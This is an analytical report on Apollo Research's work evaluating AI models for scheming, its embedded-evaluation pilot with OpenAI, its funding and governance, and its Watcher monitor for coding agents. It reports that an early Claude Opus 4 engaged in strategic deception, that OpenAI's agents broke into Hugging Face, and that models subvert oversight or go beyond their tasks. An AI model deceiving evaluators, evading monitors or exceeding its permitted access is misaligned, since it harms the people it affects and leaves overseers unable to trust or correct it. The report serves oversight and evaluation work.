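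Apollo Research's clearest attempt to stop a release came in 2025, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and recommended that Anthropic not deploy it. Apollo had found that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any leading model it had studied before. Anthropic released a later version. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo compared the two and found that the released model schemed half as often when testers gave it no goal and no nudge. With a strong nudge there was no significant change, and the released model still schemed more than any of the Sonnet models. This result is at least close to what Apollo hoped for in its 2023 plan, but the comparison can't show that the recommendation caused the improvement, since Anthropic might have trained the model further anyway. Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious, and said it would make more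 targeted recommendations in future.

By September 2026 Apollo was arguing that testing finished models is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. As an example, Apollo cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose during development, long before a final test could have caught it. Apollo proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work, so the argument serves its interests, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

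In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) the organization narrowed the question to whether models ever try to subvert their own, or their successors', alignment and control mechanisms. Developers should be able to support four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models never attempted it during internal use.
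- Someone would notice the reasoning behind it.

On 16 November 2026, Apollo and OpenAI announced a pilot that places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months and covers the same four points. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's terms, which list the claims in almost the same words Apollo had used six weeks earlier. This is written evidence that Apollo influenced a company, though only on the scope of a project in which Apollo was a party.

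The terms allow for two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo said its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work was an essential part of the deal.

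Critics compared the terms with the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the outside assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had set up the programme voluntarily and with credible partners, but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

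Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen of OpenAI said this mischaracterized the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

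If Meinke is right, Apollo can examine at most part of the first claim and has little evidence about the other three. The dispute was unresolved in early December, but it suggests that being free to describe one's limits is useful, because outsiders learned of the problem before any report came out. However, OpenAI still decides what Apollo sees, and Chen's reaction gives some idea of what can happen when an evaluator complains.

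### The pledge to admit failure

In 2023, Apollo pledged that if its best tools proved inadequate, it would make this widely known and then argue against developing potentially dangerous models. The pledge came closest to being tested in February 2026, when Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its public list of tests doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is evaluation awareness, which had already complicated its work on Sonnet 4.5, the previous Anthropic model on the list. Declining was better than issuing a reassuring verdict on weak evidence, but one sentence on a list does little to make a problem widely known.

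Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, spoke more publicly on 30 September 2026, when he told a Senate subcommittee on homeland security that capabilities were outpacing alignment and that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. He proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. Together with the published note on the precursor tests, this testimony seems to honour the first half of the pledge, and Apollo deserves credit for it.

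The second half of the pledge is less clear. Apollo's October post made the four claims a condition for safely continuing to develop frontier AI, which implies that a company unable to support them should stop. This falls short of campaigning to prevent a particular model. Apollo has mainly responded to inadequate tools by asking for better access and, in November, by accepting terms it considered too weak. This is defensible, since Apollo would learn even less as a critic without access. But the pledge sets no threshold, so nobody can really show whether Apollo has kept it.

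### Governance: activity and influence

In its first year, the governance team mostly gave advice, including responses to official consultations and recommendations for the Bletchley summit. In Washington it met congressional staff, the US AI Safety Institute, the Department of Commerce and several think tanks, and presented at events run by RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Apollo Research named no rule or decision that changed as a result. This is normal for policy work after a year, since a good submission may be one of hundreds.

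Apollo's May 2024 plan to study internal deployment turned out to be well chosen. Internal deployment is the use of AI models inside the companies that build them, which laws aimed at products can easily miss. In December 2024 Apollo made this a focus for 2025, and that year it published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on governing it. It also contributed a chapter to a legal commentary, on how the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, and co-wrote an article for TIME with Bengio. The Hugging Face break-in then gave everyone a reason to care about what models do before release. Apollo had worked on the subject early, but METR and other groups had given similar warnings, and the incident probably did more to persuade people than any of the papers.

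Apollo Research also helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. It was one of many expert contributors, and in its updates it doesn't identify any passage of the code as its own work. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is stronger evidence of Apollo's standing, because Charlotte Stix, Apollo's head of governance, led the chapter on loss of control. Other experts trusted Apollo to summarize the evidence for governments, though this doesn't show whether any government acted on the chapter.

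In May 2026 Apollo Research announced that it would open a Washington office in June, citing greatly increased interest from the US government. That is Apollo's own description, but a Senate subcommittee did call its chief executive as a witness four months later. Altman had declined an invitation to the same hearing, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause, and the senators disagreed over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

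## Money, hiring, advice and legal form

Apollo Research started with enough money for a small team but planned to grow much larger. Its launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2023 estimated a first-year funding gap of $1.4 million. Apollo thought it could use up to $4–6 million well beyond what it had, and on 4 June it raised that estimate to $7–10 million after changing its hiring plans. That summer it told potential donors on Manifund that it would probably have 15 to 30 people by the following June "if we have the funds to do so".

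Apollo Research reached the bottom of that range, growing from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. The forecast was good, considering how much less money Apollo received than it had said it could spend.

### Who paid

Apollo's first large grant was $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy in June 2023, according to the funder's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). Open Philanthropy was already funding much of the field. Apollo told Manifund's donors that it also had about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose funding round was still open, and less than $200,000 from a few others.

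Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who award the money as they see fit. Evan Hubinger gave Apollo $100,000, Tristan Hume gave $200,000, and a third regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, also contributed. *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) reported a total of $310,000, Manifund's largest grant at that point. Later donations brought Apollo's withdrawals to $339,409, according to Manifund's ledger. Apollo had asked for about $600,000 to hire three researchers, so at its own estimate of $200,000 per person, the original grant covered about one and a half.

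Before May 2024, Apollo's philanthropic grants whose amounts are public totaled roughly $2.5 million. Apollo had said it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year. It pointed out to donors that Redwood Research, another AI safety lab, had started with $10 million.

Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700 for general support. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024) dates this grant to May 2024, the month of the one-year review. Apollo had seven philanthropic sources by then but still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose two grants make up about four-fifths of the philanthropic funding for which amounts are public. The real share may be lower, since SFF's final figure could have been higher.

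Apollo also aimed to keep at least six months of runway, the time it could operate on the money it had. In 2023 it estimated that each person cost $200,000 a year, including salary, compute, office space and visas. At that rate, a team of fifteen would cost $3 million a year and need a reserve of $1.5 million. The May 2024 grant would fund this team for a little under nine months. Each further hire would add $200,000 to the annual cost and $100,000 to the reserve, so Apollo's leaders had to raise more money as the team grew.

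These figures do not come from Apollo's accounts, and the real costs may have been higher. In mid-2023 Apollo had just over $2 million, which it said would fund the existing team for about a year. At $200,000 per person per year, that would have funded seven people for about a year and a half. Apollo had set some money aside for new hires, which may explain the difference.

### What funders worried about

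The donors on Manifund liked Apollo, but several wrote down reservations. Hubinger also disclosed a conflict of interest because he had mentored Hobbhahn in a research training programme.

| Reservation | Apollo's reply in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Growing too fast (Hubinger, Anton Makiievskyi) | It lacked people, not ideas; it had experienced managers; it could pause after any hiring round | Staff doubled with no reported breakdown, but the main interpretability project was not ready to scale |
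| Too little access to the best models (Hubinger) | None in the discussion | Access was scarce in the first year; regular tests before release began in August 2024 |
| High cost per person (Abramovitch) | $200,000 covered everything, while many comparable US jobs paid more than that in starting salary alone | Pay stayed low enough to cost Apollo some candidates |
| Too much time spent raising ever more money (Abramovitch) | It had obvious uses for the money, and a short runway put off senior hires | Still a problem in December 2024 |
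| A preference for a non-profit (Abramovitch) | None, though the application already announced a plan to become a public benefit corporation | Apollo became one in January 2026 |

Apollo argued that waiting to grow was riskier than growing quickly. Its staff had worked together before, several had managed people, and a hiring round took about three months, so it could slow down much more easily than it could speed up. As far as an outsider can tell, Apollo was right about management.

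The claim that only a lack of people was holding the research back did not hold up. Makiievskyi had written that the grant looked amazing if cash was the only limit on Apollo's output, but the Local Interaction Basis then gave mostly negative results. More researchers in 2023 might have found this out sooner, or they might have spent the extra months on a method that didn't work. The funders were asking whether Apollo could absorb more people, but it was less certain whether more people would help the research.

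Abramovitch rightly suspected that raising as much as possible would always seem best from inside Apollo but wasn't best for the field as a whole. He also couldn't understand why the two big funders didn't cover the whole budget. Apollo's answer to a related question suggests one reason. Several funders had assumed someone else had already filled the gap, or wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. In the discussion, Austin Chen of Manifund reasoned similarly. He expected Apollo to raise plenty elsewhere and wondered whether regrantors should stick to smaller, earlier grants.

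Manifund later came to agree partly with Chen. In *Regranting in 2026*, a look back at its grants, Manifund called the Apollo grant "less exciting than some others" because it followed $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, though the grant was still a significant part of Apollo's early funding.

### Many applicants and few certain offers

Apollo had far more good applicants than places, and it still lost people it wanted.

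In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Hobbhahn guessed that AI safety had 2 to 20 times as much talent as jobs. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He had no solid method for this estimate and called the piece "certainly biased" because he had just founded an organization himself. But by mid-November he had run perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year, and he thought even a top-five candidate for a post was more likely to be rejected than hired. He wrote that one could probably start a handful of new organizations from the applications in Apollo's hiring round at the time alone.

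Ajeya Cotra, who handled technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied under the post that the organization wanted to spend more but didn't have the staff to assess proposals. Cotra was the only person there working mainly on technical research grants and had no team yet. Cotra had spent the first months of the job on researchers left without funding by the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and much of the time since then on renewing existing grants. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or career change, because new organizations had often led to complications.

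This means jobs are scarce partly because grantmakers are scarce. That fits Apollo's experience of slow and uncertain funding, although no public evidence shows that the shortage of grantmakers delayed Apollo's own renewal. Another commenter, who had talked with people at existing organizations, argued instead that growing is much harder than it looks because larger groups need more management and change direction more slowly.

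An employer with many qualified applicants can still struggle to hire the ones it most wants, because the best candidates have other offers. Apollo told donors on Manifund that a software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000–420,000 before equity, and that its own salaries were 2 to 10 times lower than those at the leading AI companies. It hoped to narrow the gap to 1.5 to 5 times. It also wanted more than ten months of runway, because experienced people hesitate to join an organization that might run out of money within the year.

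A year later Apollo Research wrote that the funding constraint had made it harder to hire and keep talented people. It couldn't make offers quickly enough or with enough certainty, and it couldn't match the pay people expected, so some took jobs in industry. Low pay and late offers are separate problems. Some people will accept a lower salary for work they believe in, but few can turn down a firm offer while a charity waits to hear about a grant. A longer runway would have fixed the late offers even at the same salaries.

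Hobbhahn had more or less predicted this. When some people objected that new organizations would lock up talent that the leading companies needed for their own safety work, he replied that the companies had far more money, status and computing power, and said, "If they want to snatch someone, they probably could."

Hiring got easier during 2024. In the six months to December, Apollo Research hired five more full-time staff, all of them its first choices, and applicants had become more senior. Since it was still asking for money to pay "less uncompetitive salaries", its growing reputation probably helped more than its pay. Retention is harder to assess. The leaders of the interpretability team left in 2025, but nothing public shows that pay was the reason. The organization still grew to around forty people by 2026, according to *Regranting in 2026*.

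### Nine months without official advisors

Apollo Research talked regularly to experts in its first nine months but gave none of them a formal role. It later wrote that clearly defined advisorships would have brought better and more detailed feedback. By April 2024 it was meeting regularly with three advisors: Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher; Owain Evans, whose group studies situational awareness in language models; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher.

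An expert who occasionally chats with a founder comments on whatever comes up. An advisor with a formal role can read drafts, remember what the team promised and ask what became of it. That matters most when a project is slowly going wrong, as the interpretability work may have been. Apollo kept that work secret for the first six of those nine months. An advisor bound to confidentiality could have criticized it without the risk Apollo saw in publishing, so appointing one early would have been an easy way to get some of the outside criticism that secrecy prevented.

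The advisors' effect is harder to judge. Apollo said in May 2024 that it had already noticed the benefits, but the roles were then at most a few months old. In December it called the regular calls "very helpful" but gave no example of a decision they had changed. The lesson is plausible on general grounds and takes little effort to follow, but Apollo's experience adds only modest evidence for it.

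### From a sponsored charity to a company

In its December 2024 update, Apollo said fundraising was the one challenge from its first year that it had been unable to resolve. It had kept an average of nine months of runway, comfortably above its minimum, but its leaders were still spending a lot of their time raising money, which left less for technical work and management. They wanted philanthropists to commit to giving seven-figure sums every year.

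Apollo Research began under a fiscal sponsor, the charity Rethink Priorities, which held its funds and gave it legal status. In May 2023 Apollo expected to leave the sponsorship within 6 to 12 months but had not decided on a legal form. It was considering becoming a non-profit or a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether there was a product that both made money and increased safety.

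The founders wrote that philanthropic or public sources would ideally fund Apollo entirely. They thought that auditing services or interpretability tools might sell, but that trying to maximize profits from them would create "obvious perverse incentives". They were also unsure whether reducing catastrophic risk was fully compatible with a for-profit company. Yet within weeks Apollo told Manifund's donors that it planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year, and that it might take investment from "highly aligned investors" if philanthropy fell short.

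The change took much longer than that. In late 2024 the new Apollo Research AI Foundation gained non-profit status in the United States, and Apollo planned to leave its sponsor early in 2025. Instead, on 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was spinning out of its sponsor into a PBC. It said that demand for its work was growing quickly and that safety research needed to happen on a much larger scale, which a company could reach more easily. It did not cite fundraising trouble, although that was one of the two conditions the founders had set in 2023, and Apollo had said a year before the change that the problem was still unsolved.

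The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first ("seed") investment round, which Apollo described as oversubscribed. Apollo did not give the amount, but Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* estimates it at about $20 million, more than four times the total of the publicly known grants listed above. Philanthropic funding would continue to pay for part of the governance and research work.

The new company also bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit, at a price set by an outside valuation firm. The price mattered because donors had paid for that work, and setting it too low would have benefited investors at the donors' expense. Apollo published neither the price nor the firm's name, so outsiders can't check whether the deal was fair. The non-profit's remaining funds are to go to its original mission, such as building up the field of evaluations.

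### Watcher, and the risk of being "pulled sideways"

The investment pays for a product team, whose product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents. One part of Watcher works in real time, blocking unwanted actions or steering the agent back on track. Another lets a company search past and current activity for failures. In May 2026 Apollo Research said its monitoring team covers immediate problems, such as an agent leaking passwords or going beyond its task, as well as scheming and attempts to subvert oversight. According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher processes trillions of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) each month for agent-building firms and multinationals.

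Hobbhahn argued for this in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal post published alongside the announcement. He wrote that some tools can be profitable and also make much more capable future systems safer, and that in those cases paying customers provide faster and better feedback than ordinary research does. The argument holds only if what a company learns by stopping today's agents from leaking data carries over to future systems that might scheme. If too little carries over, Hobbhahn wrote, the product is a distraction. He thought monitoring was the most promising case but acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

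Hobbhahn also described how it could go wrong. A company might start by selling safety tests and end up selling tests and training environments that make models more capable, because those earn more. Or it might find that AI developers are too small a market and drift towards ordinary business customers. He called this getting "pulled sideways" and said he worried about motivated reasoning, since people can nearly always argue that a profitable compromise will help safety in the long run.

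One commenter on the post made such an argument, saying that founders should find whatever product succeeds, even if it isn't the best one for safety, and come back a year later with more capital to build a second. This is very close to the reasoning Hobbhahn had just warned against, that growth now is justified by a bigger safety budget later, though it may well be sound business advice.

Apollo already sells Watcher to the kind of business customer Hobbhahn warned about. This doesn't prove drift, because Apollo has an argument for transfer and has promised to publish its monitoring research so that AI developers can improve their own systems. A better sign will be whether Apollo keeps publishing that research when customers would rather its engineers worked for them.

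### An evaluator with investors and customers

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by a ControlAI adviser, argues that an evaluator's verdict is worth little if the evaluator has reasons to please the company it evaluates. This objection doesn't depend on Apollo's legal form. AI companies decide whether evaluators get access to their models, when, and under what confidentiality terms. The adviser reports hearing from insiders who say they can't publicly oppose AI companies for fear of losing access, and finds it telling that evaluators list these companies as "partners" on their websites. A critical commenter defended the movement of staff between evaluators and companies as normal in regulated industries, where expertise is scarce, but called the fear of losing access a much better criticism.

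As a company, Apollo has investors who expect a return, and the AI developers it tests are also potential buyers of its monitoring tools. It could now lose sales as well as access if it writes a harsh report.

*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published eight weeks before the change, sets out most of Apollo's answer. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price for its evaluations and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It takes no separate grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organization do not take part in evaluating it. Apollo describes charging the evaluated party as a temporary arrangement until the field develops something better.

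These rules are sensible and deal with the most obvious conflicts, but not with a client's power to withhold repeat business. The fee may be the same whatever Apollo finds, but the client can still decide not to come back, and most of the tests on Apollo's public list were for OpenAI. The published rules also don't mention selling Watcher to a company whose models Apollo evaluates. Having individuals step aside doesn't help when the whole organization has the conflict, because nobody is left to take over.

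The other safeguard is on the board, where Apollo Research reserved the third seat, and the sixth once the board is that large, for "mission directors". These directors are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Kokotajlo, the former advisor, took the first of these seats. He knows the work well and can object as a board member. But the board had three seats in January 2026, so the other two directors can outvote him, and Apollo announced no veto. It said it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

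Apollo's conduct so far is somewhat reassuring. In late 2026 it publicly complained about the access it was getting from OpenAI, its most frequent client, which a captured evaluator would not be expected to do. Apollo has not publicly faced the harder case of reaching an unfavourable verdict on a company that is also a large Watcher customer.
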